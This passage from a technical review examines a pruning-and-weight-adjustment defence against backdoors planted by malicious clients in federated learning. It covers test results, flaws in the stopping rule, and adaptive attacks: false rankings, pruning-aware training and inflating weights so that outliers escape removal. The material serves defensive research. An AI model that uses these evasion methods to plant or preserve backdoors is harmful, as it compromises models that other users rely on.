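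Majority voting may take longer, because the server has to choose a pruning rate before it knows how many neurons it can safely remove. Rates between 30% and 70% worked well in the experiments, but a server with a different model might have to try several rates, with clients voting again for each one.

If the server has no validation set, or one too small to represent the clients' data, it adds one round in which it sends the combined pruning order back to the clients. Each client prunes its own copy of the model in that order, measures accuracy on its own data at different pruning rates, and reports the results. The server then decides how far to prune.

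Wu and colleagues leave open how the server should combine the accuracy reports, which is a difficult choice when some clients are malicious and the data is non-IID. Suppose ten clients hold three digits each, so that about three of them have sevens. If the server prunes a neuron needed to recognize sevens, those three clients report lower accuracy and the other seven report no change. This lowers the average of the ten reports but not the median. However, the average is easy to manipulate. One attacker who falsely reports a 20-point drop lowers it by two points, which could be enough to stop the pruning before the server removes the backdoor neurons.

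Later work avoids the need for client reports by making a stronger assumption. In *FLAIN*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2024) assume that the server has its own auxiliary dataset, which it can use both to find the low-activation neurons and to decide when to stop.

### Pruning alone on MNIST

Wu and colleagues tested pruning by itself on MNIST with ten clients, one of them malicious. Each client held three digits, and the last convolutional layer had 50 neurons. They ran 18 attacks, each of which made the model read one digit as another when the trigger was present. Nine attacks made it read 9 as each of the other digits, and the other nine did the reverse. Before pruning, every attack succeeded on at least 99.6% of triggered images.

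Rank aggregation reduced attack success to below 10% for five of the 18 attacks, and majority voting did so for seven, including those five. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success, in per cent, for five of the 18 attacks.

| Attack | Clean accuracy: before / ranks / votes | Attack success: before / ranks / votes | Neurons deleted: ranks / votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 read as 2 | 98.6 / 96.5 / 95.8 | 100 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 36 / 37 |
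| 9 read as 0 | 98.5 / 96.2 / 95.7 | 100 / 100 / 99.9 | 35 / 40 |
| 9 read as 4 | 98.7 / 94.7 / 95.2 | 100 / 100 / 0.5 | 34 / 35 |
| 1 read as 9 | 98.7 / 95.9 / 96.4 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 0.3 | 38 / 38 |
| 3 read as 9 | 97.2 / 90.6 / 95.8 | 99.8 / 100 / 99.3 | 30 / 32 |

Pruning either succeeded, leaving at most 6.7% of triggered images with the attacker's label, or failed, leaving at least 97.6%. Attack success after rank aggregation averages 72% over the 18 cases, but no individual model had a rate near that average. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.6 percentage points on average with either method, from 98.4% to 95.8%, whether or not pruning removed the backdoor. Rank aggregation removed about as many neurons when it succeeded (36 on average) as when it failed (35).

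Seven successes against five is weak evidence that voting is the better method. The results give one figure per attack, with no repeated runs. Wu and colleagues also plotted the two methods side by side for two of the attacks and found almost identical effects.

They concluded that success depends heavily on which digits the attacker chooses, but another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They kept the victim digit at 9 and the target at 1, and varied the trigger from one pixel to nine. Pruning removed the nine-pixel backdoor, leaving 2.3% attack success, but the backdoors with one, three, five and seven pixels all stayed at 96.9% or higher. In the main experiment, pruning had removed a backdoor with the same pair of digits, reducing attack success to 0.4% with ranks and 0.6% with votes. So either the trigger matters too, or the outcome varies a good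 deal between training runs.

### How the stopping rule can save the backdoor

The server uses only clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. In the MNIST experiments, Wu and colleagues stopped when accuracy fell by more than 1% between consecutive checks.

This rule limits the accuracy lost at each step but not the total. Ten deletions that each lower accuracy by half a point would lower it by five points without triggering the rule. That may partly explain why rank aggregation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in the attack that made the model read 3 as 9. The backdoor survived anyway. The pseudocode in the conference version uses a fixed accuracy threshold instead, which does limit the total loss. As printed, however, it returns the first network at or below the threshold, and a server would do better to keep the previous one.

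The more serious problem is that the server can stop pruning before it removes the backdoor. In the attacks that made 9 read as 2 and as 0, the server could delete more than 30 of the 50 neurons without affecting clean accuracy or the backdoor. With target 2, attack success then collapsed before clean accuracy dropped, so the server had removed the backdoor by the time it stopped. With target 0, clean accuracy dropped first, and the server stopped, as the rule requires, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered image. Attack success did eventually fall, but only after further deletions had damaged the model's ordinary performance.

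The server cannot tell which of these two models is clean and which is fully backdoored. Using ranks, it would have measured a drop in clean accuracy from 98.6% to 96.5% after deleting 36 neurons from one model, and from 98.5% to 96.2% after deleting 35 from the other.

According to Wu and colleagues, the failures occur when the network uses the same neurons for the backdoor and for ordinary digits, because the server then cannot remove the backdoor without damaging digit recognition. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a later defence, calls this neuron entanglement and still lists it among the main weaknesses of pruning.

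Entanglement cannot explain all 13 failures of rank aggregation. In the attack that made the model classify 1 as 9, both methods deleted 38 neurons. Rank aggregation left the attack success rate at 99.9%, while voting reduced it to 0.3% and kept slightly higher clean accuracy. Both methods started from a model with the same recorded accuracy and attack success rate, presumably the same network. If so, the server could have deleted the backdoor neurons without losing more accuracy, but rank aggregation put them too late in the pruning order. The attack that made the model classify 9 as 4 shows the same pattern.

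Non-IID data can produce such a mistake even when every client is honest. The three clients that have sevens might give rank 45 to the neuron that responds only to sevens, while the other seven clients give it rank 5, for a mean of 17. The server then prunes it before a backdoor neuron that all ten clients rank at 20. Accuracy on sevens drops, and pruning ends with the backdoor neuron still in place.

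In the other 11 attacks, neither ranks nor votes removed the backdoor. The experiments don't show how many of those failures came from shared neurons and how many from a poor pruning order. Ranking the same networks' neurons on pooled clean data would have helped to separate the two causes. Wu and colleagues instead added a step that doesn't depend on the order, in which the server sets unusually large weights in the pruned layer to zero.

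## Limiting extreme weights and retraining after pruning, 2020 to 2022

The last step in Wu and colleagues' procedure is extreme-weight adjustment, which sets unusually large weights to zero. After pruning and before this adjustment, the server can ask the clients to fine-tune the model.

### Why a backdoor might need large weights

In a simplified example, a network's last convolutional layer feeds the class scores directly. On an image of a 9, ten neurons each add 1 to the score for "9", and the attacker wants the trigger to change the answer to "1". If the attack relies on two backdoor neurons, together they must add more than 10 to the score for "1", so on average each must contribute over five times as much as an ordinary neuron. Wu and colleagues argue that this requires extreme inputs or extreme weights, so they normalise every input image to keep trigger pixels from having enormous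 values, and they remove the extreme weights.

The argument assumes that the neurons supporting the right label outnumber those supporting the attacker's label. An attacker with twelve backdoor neurons would need each to contribute only 0.84, less than an ordinary neuron does. Pruning is supposed to make the assumption true by deleting the spare neurons, many of which a backdoor could otherwise use.

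Adjusting weights only in the last convolutional layer could also miss a backdoor, because a neuron's contribution depends on its weights in two layers. Its incoming weights, in the last convolutional layer, set how strongly it responds, and its outgoing weights, in the next layer, set how much that response counts. With ReLU, halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias halves its output, and doubling its outgoing weights exactly compensates. The same backdoor could therefore have its large weights in the next layer, which the server does not adjust. Only experiments can show whether federated training puts them in the last convolutional layer instead.

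### How the server applies the rule

The server computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the weights in the last convolutional layer and picks a threshold $\Delta$. Each weight $w$ then becomes

$$w'=\begin{cases}w & \text{if } \mu-\Delta\sigma\le w\le\mu+\Delta\sigma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The server starts with a large $\Delta$, which affects few weights, and lowers it in small steps. It stops when clean accuracy falls below a set limit or the loss, a measure of the model's error, rises above a set limit.

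In an invented example, the weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A backdoor neuron has incoming weights of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, and the trigger supplies an input of 10 to each, so the neuron outputs 7.5. At $\Delta=5$ the limits are ±0.50 and nothing changes. At $\Delta=3$ the server zeroes the weight of 0.45, which reduces the output to 3.0, and at $\Delta=2$ it also zeroes the weight of 0.25, which reduces the output to 0.5. An ordinary neuron with weights of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 keeps all of them at $\Delta=2$. At $\Delta=1$ it would lose the two larger weights, reducing its output on the same inputs from 3.5 to 0.8. Clean accuracy would drop, so the server should go back to $\Delta=2$.

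The rule also removes large negative weights, which makes sense because a backdoor can suppress the right label as well as promote the wrong one.

Any network, attacked or not, can have weights outside the limits, so finding them is not evidence of a backdoor. If the weights followed a normal distribution, about 3 in every 1,000 would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

The server needs no client reports for this step, so malicious clients cannot distort it with false rankings, regardless of their number. The server still needs a way to measure clean accuracy. In the two attacks that Wu and colleagues plot, which made the model read 9 as 0 and 9 as 2, attack success fell while $\Delta$ was still large and clean accuracy had hardly changed.

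### Adjustment without pruning

Wu and colleagues tested adjustment separately on unpruned MNIST models of two sizes, with the same 18 combinations of victim and target digit as in the pruning test. The smaller network had 8 neurons in its first convolutional layer and 16 in its second. The larger one had 20 and 50, like the network in the pruning test.

| | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
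| Average clean accuracy after adjustment | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| Average attack success after adjustment | 3.2% | 42.5% |
| Attacks reduced to below 10% | 16 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Average number of weights zeroed | 30 | 137 |

On the larger network, attack success ranged from 0.3% to 99.2%. Unlike pruning, adjustment often weakened a backdoor without removing it, leaving 11 of the 18 attacks with success rates between 10% and 72%.

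Wu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in the larger network can use many redundant neurons, which "can dominate through numbers" without any of them needing an extreme weight. They wrote in the 2020 preprint that adjustment did not lower attack success on the larger network at all, so the average of 42.5% measured in the 2022 paper is a milder result than they first described.

*TrojanDam* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It reports that backdoors in federated models are effective when they use redundant neurons, because honest clients' updates to those neurons hardly conflict with the attacker's. But this doesn't show that those neurons have small weights, and Wu and colleagues did not count the backdoor neurons in either network.

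The server may also have zeroed a smaller share of the last convolutional layer's weights in the larger network. That layer connects 20 neurons to 50 in the larger network and 8 to 16 in the small one. If the filters were the same size, the larger layer had almost eight times as many weights, but the server zeroed only about four and a half times as many. Part of the gap between the two networks could come from stopping earlier on the larger one.

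On a network of this size, adjusting extreme weights on its own still worked better than pruning on its own. Rank-based pruning left average attack success at 72% and clean accuracy at 95.8%, while adjustment left them at 42.5% and 97.5%. These figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is approximate.

### Weights in other backdoored models

Other researchers have looked for traces of backdoors in a network's weights, with results that support the general idea more than the exact rule. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, studied the final layer, which has one row of weights for each label. If $f(x)$ holds the features of an image from class $i$, and $W_i$ and $W_t$ are the rows for the right label and the target, the trigger has to overcome a lead of

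$$W_i f(x)-W_t f(x)$$

Training pushes each row towards the features of the images that carry its label. The attacker gives the target label to triggered images from every class, so the target row accumulates features from every class. The average weight in the target row should rise because these features are never negative with ReLU.

Fields and colleagues used this to detect backdoors without any data, by checking whether one row's average stood out from the rest. On a benchmark of image classifiers with coloured polygons as triggers, one setting of the test missed 2% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. But the rise did not always come from extreme weights. In two of the three models whose weights they plot, many slightly negative weights had become slightly positive, and only the third had noticeably more large weights. Deleting outlying weights would leave most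 of the change in the first two models.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, still describes a build-up of positive weights as a general sign of universal triggers, which work on inputs from any class. Wu and colleagues planted backdoors for one victim class at a time. Each had to overcome the evidence for only that class, so the argument about accumulating features from every class does not directly apply.

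The pattern also does not appear in every kind of model. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) examines backdoored models that detect software defects. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time, but the weights for the target label showed no major shift, even when the attacker could train only the final layer.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) proposed a method closer to extreme-weight adjustment in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They also set a threshold a number of standard deviations above the mean, but they score whole channels and delete those that score above the threshold. The score is the spectral norm of the channel's weights arranged as a matrix, which limits how much the channel's output can change for a given change in its input. A channel that detects a small trigger should have a high score, because a few altered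 pixels have to change its output a lot.

This score can detect a backdoor channel that has no extreme weights. A matrix with one weight of 1.0 and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of 1.0, and so does a matrix of a hundred weights of 0.1. The second channel might pass the test of Wu and colleagues, which checks each weight separately.

Zheng and colleagues tested their method on centrally trained CIFAR-10 models with seven attacks. Without using any data, it reduced average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Fine-pruning with 500 clean images reduced average attack success only to 39.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. These results suggest that unusually large weights are a useful clue to backdoor neurons, at least when one party trains the model and most of the triggers are universal. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated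 Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) still lists large weights among the signs that current methods use, along with inactivity on clean data and sensitivity to adversarial noise.

### Retraining with the attacker present

In federated fine-tuning, the clients train the pruned model the same way they trained the original, until clean accuracy stops improving. This usually took about ten rounds in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

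A malicious client can take part in all of those rounds, using its triggered images and false labels. Honest clients have no triggered images, so training on their data doesn't teach the model to ignore the trigger. The attacker therefore only has to reteach the backdoor to a network that has already learned the ordinary task.

The deleted neurons stay deleted, so the attacker can no longer hide a backdoor in them. But the server also helps the attacker by sending out the pruned model, which reveals which neurons it kept. Training that model on poisoned data is the central step of the pruning-aware attack that Liu and colleagues designed in 2018, and it happens in the federated procedure as part of ordinary retraining.

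Excluding the attacker from fine-tuning might not remove an existing backdoor either. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues retrained a backdoored MNIST model for one pass over a clean tenth of the training data, and attack success fell only from 99.9% to 93.4%. Whether or not attackers take part, fine-tuning mainly serves to recover clean accuracy, and the server relies on adjusting extreme weights to deal with any backdoor that remains.

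Three of the four researchers later proposed a way to restore accuracy without the clients. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, a 2023 workshop paper, subtracts the attacker's past updates from the global model, then restores the lost accuracy through knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. This avoids the problem with federated fine-tuning, but the malicious client must be known and the server must have kept that client's updates.

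### Results of the full procedure

Wu and colleagues tested the combined steps on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Each of the ten clients held images from three classes. In the Fashion-MNIST tests, one client was malicious and the trigger was a single pixel. On CIFAR-10, four malicious clients carried out the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues. The table shows average clean accuracy followed by average attack success, in per cent.

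| Dataset | No defence | Pruning and adjustment | Pruning, fine-tuning and adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3 / 99.7 | 94.4 / 8.4 | 96.9 / 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.1 / 99.7 | 82.5 / 1.9 | 86.4 / 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.4 / 87.6 | 71.1 / 13.0 | 71.5 / 32.7 |

On MNIST, pruning by rank alone reduced the success rate to below 10% for only five of 18 attacks. Pruning with weight adjustment did so for 13, and adding fine-tuning brought the total to 15. The failures were also milder, with a highest success rate of 26.3% after the full procedure, for the attack that made the model classify 3s as 9s.

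Fine-tuning improved both averages on MNIST, so retraining with an attacker present does not always leave a stronger backdoor. It also helped one badly damaged model, from the attack that made 9 read as 5. That model's clean accuracy fell from 98.5% to 86.6% without fine-tuning, but only to 94.6% with it.

On Fashion-MNIST, pruning lowered average clean accuracy from 88.1% to 82.8%, and adjustment lowered it by another 0.3 points. Pruning removed most of the backdoor in seven of the nine attacks but failed in the other two, leaving attack success at 93.6% and 87.7%. Adjustment then reduced these rates to 0.2% and 3.2%, the clearest case of it removing backdoors that pruning missed. Fine-tuning recovered 3.9 points of clean accuracy but raised attack success by 4.5 points.

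The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points and attack success by 19.7 points. All nine attacks made the model misclassify trucks, each as a different class. The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on how well pruning had worked, as the average attack success in the two groups shows.

| Target classes | After pruning | After pruning and adjustment | After pruning, fine-tuning and adjustment |
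|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, deer, dog, ship | 7.6% | 8.7% | 47.9% |
| Airplane, automobile, bird, frog, horse | 77.8% | 16.5% | 20.6% |

The four attacks that pruning had almost removed were the four that ended up strongest after the full procedure. This may be because pruning removed the original backdoor neurons in these models, and the attackers then built a new backdoor from the remaining neurons during fine-tuning. If they spread it over many neurons, it would not have needed extreme weights, and adjustment would have had little to remove. In the other five models, the original backdoor survived pruning, and adjustment could still weaken it. Wu and colleagues do not report attack success between fine-tuning and adjustment, which would help to test this explanation. The Fashion-MNIST results show the same pattern, but the difference is small.

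The abstract of the 2022 paper reports that attack success on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 70%, with less than 2% loss of accuracy. Those figures come from tests without fine-tuning, in which attack success fell by 74.6 percentage points. With the full procedure, which includes fine-tuning, it fell by 54.9 points, and almost a third of triggered images still received the attacker's label. The introduction also states that the method reduced average attack success to less than 2% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the tables support this only for Fashion-MNIST without fine-tuning. The lowest MNIST average in the full tests is 4.7%.

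It is also unclear which network produced the CIFAR-10 results. The 2020 version describes one with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The 2022 version describes VGG11, which has eight convolutional layers, but reports exactly the same results for all nine attacks. Two different networks are unlikely to give identical numbers, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. This matters because adjustment had worked much better on a small MNIST network than on a larger one. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the CIFAR-10 results can't show how well adjustment works on a deeper network.

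Wu and colleagues also tested their method without requiring every client to take part in every training round. They used 50 clients, five of them malicious, and the server randomly chose between 5 and 25 clients for each round. On MNIST, pruning and adjustment still greatly reduced attack success, and the number of clients chosen made little difference.

### One threshold for five triggers

Whether a backdoor survives can depend on how far the server lowers $\Delta$. When Wu and colleagues tested triggers of one to nine pixels, they kept $\Delta$ at 3 for the adjustment after pruning. The table shows clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

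| Trigger | After pruning | After adjustment at Δ = 3 | Weights zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 97.3 / 98.7 | 97.2 / 0.4 | 131 |
| 3 pixels | 96.6 / 100 | 97.0 / 34.8 | 139 |
| 5 pixels | 97.0 / 100 | 95.2 / 1.4 | 138 |
| 7 pixels | 96.2 / 96.9 | 96.8 / 32.9 | 138 |
| 9 pixels | 97.6 / 2.3 | 96.2 / 0.5 | 133 |

Attack success did not rise or fall steadily with the size of the trigger. The number of weights zeroed does not explain the failures either, since the server zeroed 138 for both the five-pixel and the seven-pixel trigger. Wu and colleagues conclude that some patterns resist pruning more and others resist adjustment more, but each trigger was run only once, so the differences could also be due to chance.

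They attribute the remaining 34.8% and 32.9% to the fixed threshold and expect that a better choice of $\Delta$ would reduce them further. (The 2022 paper recommends increasing $\Delta$ here, but "increasing" must be a mistake for "lowering", because a higher value leaves more weights in place.) This is plausible because clean accuracy rose slightly during adjustment in both cases, so a server monitoring it would have continued. With five and nine pixels, however, $\Delta=3$ had already lowered accuracy by 1.8 and 1.4 points. No single value suited all five models, although they shared an architecture and task.

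Zheng and colleagues had similar trouble reusing a threshold across architectures. Values of 3 to 4 standard deviations generally worked for their channel scores, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. A server can adapt to such differences by using clean accuracy to tune the threshold, provided the backdoor disappears before accuracy starts to fall.

### How fair was the comparison with Neural Cleanse?

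Wu and colleagues compared the full procedure with one other repair method, *Neural Cleanse*. That method tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible target label $y_t$, the defender looks for a small pattern that makes the network assign that label to clean images of every other class:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how far it replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term penalises the network $f$ for giving any label other than $y_t$, the second penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the rest, the defender treats it as the target of a backdoor. The defender can then prune the neurons that respond to the reconstructed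 trigger, or retrain the model on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse: clean accuracy / attack success | Full procedure: clean accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.0 / 3.8 | 96.9 / 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8 / 94.7 | 86.4 / 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 / 47.9 | 71.5 / 32.7 |

Some of the conditions favoured Neural Cleanse. It used the test images, because the server could not use the clients' data. Wu and colleagues also tried several learning rates and kept the result with the lowest attack success, which a real defender could not do without knowing the trigger. But selecting on attack success alone could have favoured settings that reduced clean accuracy, which may be why clean accuracy on MNIST was as low as 93.0%.

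The type of backdoor probably put Neural Cleanse at a larger disadvantage. The standard search looks for one trigger that works on images of every class, but these backdoors were meant for a single victim class. For such backdoors, Wang, Yao and colleagues had proposed searching every pair of source and target labels separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels, and reported that this worked on an MNIST backdoor. Wu and colleagues do not describe making this change. The failure on Fashion-MNIST fits this explanation, since a one-pixel trigger that worked on every class should have stood out as unusually small.

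In their main MNIST test, which used a universal trigger, Wang, Yao and colleagues reduced attack success from 99.9% to 0.6% and kept clean accuracy at 97.7%. That test used central training and a different attack, so it does not show that Neural Cleanse would have won a fair comparison. The results of Wu and colleagues are reasonable evidence that the standard method handles backdoors for a single class badly. They are weaker evidence that federated pruning and adjustment beat trigger reconstruction in general. They also include no comparison with fine-pruning, which could have used the same test images.

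### Discouraging large weights during training

Clients can keep weights small during training instead of deleting large ones afterwards. L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a large weight lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. Wu and colleagues found that applying this to all layers could harm clean accuracy, and tried it on the last convolutional layer alone.

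They trained MNIST models with penalty coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 while the attacker scaled its updates by a factor of three. A large enough coefficient made the backdoor much harder to plant but also lowered clean accuracy. Restricting large weights in that layer during training therefore also weakens the backdoor, which supports the idea that the backdoor benefits from them. However, each client applies the penalty in its own training, so a malicious client can leave it out.

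## Attackers who know about the pruning: the designers' own tests, 2020 to 2022

Wu and colleagues considered three ways a malicious client could prepare if it knew how the server would repair the model. The client can send a false ranking so that the backdoor neurons come late in the pruning order. It can train the backdoor into neurons that clean images also need, as in the pruning-aware attack of 2018. Or it can keep the backdoor's weights small enough to avoid extreme-weight adjustment.

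The designers tested these attacks with 10% of the clients malicious, which would be one attacker in their usual group of ten. They report that false rankings and the pruning-aware attack "nearly do not influence the defense results", and that pruning greatly weakened the attack with limited weights. Neither version of the paper names the dataset or gives figures for these tests, so the reported weakening could mean a fall in attack success from 100% to 40% or from 100% to 1%.

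The missing figures matter most for false rankings. In the main MNIST experiments, rank-based pruning alone failed against 13 of 18 attacks, and false rankings could hardly make those results worse. A more informative test would show whether one client submitting a false ranking can preserve the backdoor in the other five.

### How far a false ranking moves a neuron

With $C$ neurons and $N$ clients, one liar can move a neuron's mean rank by at most $(C-1)/N$ places, as explained earlier. The shifts add up when several clients lie together, so $m$ liars can move a neuron by at most

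$$\frac{m(C-1)}{N}$$

With 50 neurons and ten clients, one client that sends a false ranking can shift a neuron's average rank by up to 4.9 places, and four can shift it by up to 19.6. Wu and colleagues had four attackers among ten clients in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but they do not say that those attackers sent false rankings.

The five-neuron example from the description of rank aggregation shows the effect on the pruning order. Suppose neuron 5 carries the backdoor and each liar reports ranks 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5 for neurons 1 to 5. The table gives the mean ranks.

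| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest clients | 2.67 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 4.33 | 1.00 |
| Three honest clients and one liar | 2.50 | 4.25 | 2.00 | 4.25 | 2.00 |
| Three honest clients and two liars | 2.40 | 4.00 | 1.80 | 4.20 | 2.60 |

One lying client brings neuron 5 level with neuron 3, so the server may now delete neuron 3 first. Two lying clients move neuron 5 past both neuron 3 and neuron 1. If the model relies on neuron 1 for ordinary images, deleting it lowers accuracy, and the server stops pruning with neuron 5 still in place.

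An attacker gains by ranking useful neurons lower as well as by ranking backdoor neurons higher. Suppose ten clients each rank 50 neurons, and one attacker's honest ranking would put a backdoor neuron at 10 and a useful neuron at 40. By reporting 50 and 1 instead, the attacker raises the backdoor neuron's mean rank by 4.0 places and lowers the useful neuron's by 3.9. The gap between them shifts by 7.9 places, well over the most that one client can shift any single neuron's mean rank.

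This is still not enough to save a backdoor neuron that every honest client ranks near the bottom. If nine honest clients give it rank 5 and the attacker gives it rank 50, its mean rank is 9.5. The server deleted about 35 of the 50 neurons in the MNIST tests, so it would almost certainly delete this one. A single attacker can save a backdoor neuron only when the neuron is already close to the point where pruning stops.

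### Later evidence on false rankings

Researchers have since studied the same problem in *FRL*, the training method in which clients rank a network's connections and the server keeps the top half. Its designers, Mozaffari and colleagues, argued that malicious clients could do the most damage by working out an honest combined ranking and submitting it in reverse. When 20% of clients did this, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 but by only 0.1 points on MNIST.

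*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more damaging attack than reversing the ranking. It derives the same limit on what $m$ malicious clients can do, and points out that a reversed ranking mostly moves connections that are too far from the cut-off to cross it. The paper's attack rearranges only the connections that can cross. With 20% of clients malicious, it cut accuracy from 85.3% to about 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.6% to about 44% on MNIST. *Beyond Denial-of-Service* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used false rankings to hold a model's accuracy at a level the attacker chose.

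These attackers wanted to damage accuracy and could lie in hundreds of training rounds, whereas a server that prunes a finished model may ask for rankings only once, so the results don't show that one false ranking would save a backdoor. But they do show that the strength of a test using false rankings depends on how the attacker builds them. Wu and colleagues say only that the attacker ranked backdoor neurons above essential ones.

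Gong and colleagues also calculated that one liar among 25 clients could move 11% of connections across the cut-off on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, and that if 40% of clients lied, they could move all of them. Gong and colleagues' attack on MNIST did more damage as the clients' data became more skewed, because honest clients then disagreed and more connections ended up near the cut-off.

The same should happen with neurons. Suppose a lying client raises a neuron's mean rank by 2.0 places. If the honest clients agree on the order, the means are about one place apart and the neuron passes two others. If they disagree enough that the 50 means all fall between 15 and 35, the means are about 0.4 apart and the neuron passes five. Wu and colleagues ran most of their experiments with three digits per client, but they don't say which data distribution they used for the adaptive attacks.

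### Whether voting requires a majority of attackers

The server deletes neurons in order of their vote share, starting with the lowest, until accuracy drops, so an attacker only has to raise the backdoor neuron's share above that of some neuron the model needs. Wu and colleagues write that an attacker would need to control most of the clients to manipulate majority voting. Their claim would hold if the server instead kept every neuron with more than half the votes and deleted the rest.

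If three clients in ten have sevens, as in the earlier example, a neuron that responds only to sevens may get 0.3 of the votes to keep it. Four lying clients can give a backdoor neuron a share of 0.4, even if all six honest clients vote to delete it. The server then deletes the neuron for sevens first, accuracy drops, and pruning may stop before the backdoor neuron is deleted.

Even under a true majority rule, the protection depends on honest clients agreeing with one another. Mozaffari and colleagues analysed a simplified vote in which a connection survives if more than half of $n$ clients choose it. Let $p$ be the probability that an honest client votes for a useful connection, and let a share $\alpha$ of the clients vote the opposite way from how they honestly would. The probability that the vote wrongly removes the connection is then at most

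$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}{2n\left(p+\alpha(1-2p)-\tfrac12\right)}$$

as long as the bracket is positive. For 25 clients with 20% of them malicious, this gives 12.5% when $p=0.9$ and 38% when $p=0.7$. For the neuron that responds only to sevens, $p$ might be about 0.3, and a majority would vote to delete it without any attacker taking part.

### Raising the number of attackers

In a new experiment in the 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues increased the number of attackers among ten MNIST clients, starting from one. They plotted the results but did not list the numbers. As the number of attackers grew, pruning stopped finding the backdoor neurons, because the attackers' reports moved those neurons up the combined order. The full procedure, with fine-tuning and weight adjustment, still removed most of the backdoor when more than half the clients were malicious.

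Wu and colleagues credit the weight adjustment, which doesn't use client reports and so can't be distorted by false ones. But attackers can still influence the weights through training. Suppose a layer's weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so that the limits at $\Delta=3$ are ±0.30. If attackers push 1% of the weights out to ±1.0, in equal numbers on each side, the standard deviation rises to 0.14 and the limits widen to ±0.42. A backdoor weight of 0.40 would then survive. This attack works only against a fixed $\Delta$, because a server that keeps lowering $\Delta$ until accuracy falls will still remove the weight. However, if that server has no validation data and asks the clients to measure accuracy, attackers can send it false results.

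The experiment also covers only MNIST, where the complete defence had worked best. Reliance on easy datasets is common. In their review, Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and they doubt that such results carry over well to realistic conditions.

### Can the attacker learn which neurons will survive?

An attacker who wants to put a backdoor into neurons that the server will keep has to know or guess which ones those are. In their 2020 preprint, Wu and colleagues call it "nearly impossible" for an attacker to obtain the final pruning mask, the record of which neurons the server deletes, but they assumed in their test that the attacker had it. The attacker then avoids the masked neurons when training on triggered images. Unlike the 2018 attacker, this one doesn't need to build decoys, because honest training leaves plenty of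 dormant neurons for the server to delete.

The designers do not explain where this mask came from. The attacker needs it during training, but clients rank the neurons only after training has finished. A mask from an earlier run might not match, since another run can leave different neurons dormant, and the simulated attacker would then have been weaker than described.

A real attacker may not need the server's mask. The attacker that Liu and colleagues designed in 2018 found the dormant neurons by pruning its own trained network. A malicious client in federated learning receives the global model whenever it takes part in training, so it can rank the neurons on its own images. With images of only three digits, its ranking will be imperfect, but several malicious clients can pool their rankings.

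Gong and colleagues found that attackers in *FRL* who had not seen any honest client's ranking could identify over 98% of the connections that they could move across the cut-off when the data was IID, and over 95% when it was not. For the second figure, the attackers used the combined ranking from the previous round, which a server that prunes only once would not have sent out. Guessing from their own data was less reliable when clients held different data.

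A server without validation data also reveals which neurons it is likely to prune, because it sends every client the combined pruning order. An attacker can test that order on its own images to estimate where the server will stop. Training is over by then, but the attacker can still use this information if fine-tuning follows.

During fine-tuning, attackers do not need to guess the mask, because the server sends out the pruned model and does not prune again. Keeping the mask secret therefore protects only training before pruning.

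The fine-tuning results are therefore the closest thing to published figures for a pruning-aware attack on the federated method. Adding fine-tuning slightly lowered average attack success on MNIST but raised it from 13.0% to 32.7% on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues do not describe these attackers as trying to evade the weight adjustment, so a more careful attacker might have done better.

### Small weights in active neurons

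An attacker can prepare for the weight adjustment by limiting its model's weights during training. It can compute the layer's mean and standard deviation from the global model and estimate $\Delta$ by lowering the threshold on its own copy until accuracy falls. It must limit the weights of the model it wants the server to end up with, but its scaled-up submission can contain much larger values because the server adjusts only the averaged model.

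Wu and colleagues found that pruning greatly weakened this attack. They reason that a backdoor without large weights has to rely on many dormant neurons, which the server then deletes. They argue that the pruning-aware attack failed because a backdoor confined to active neurons needs large weights, which the server sets to zero during weight adjustment.

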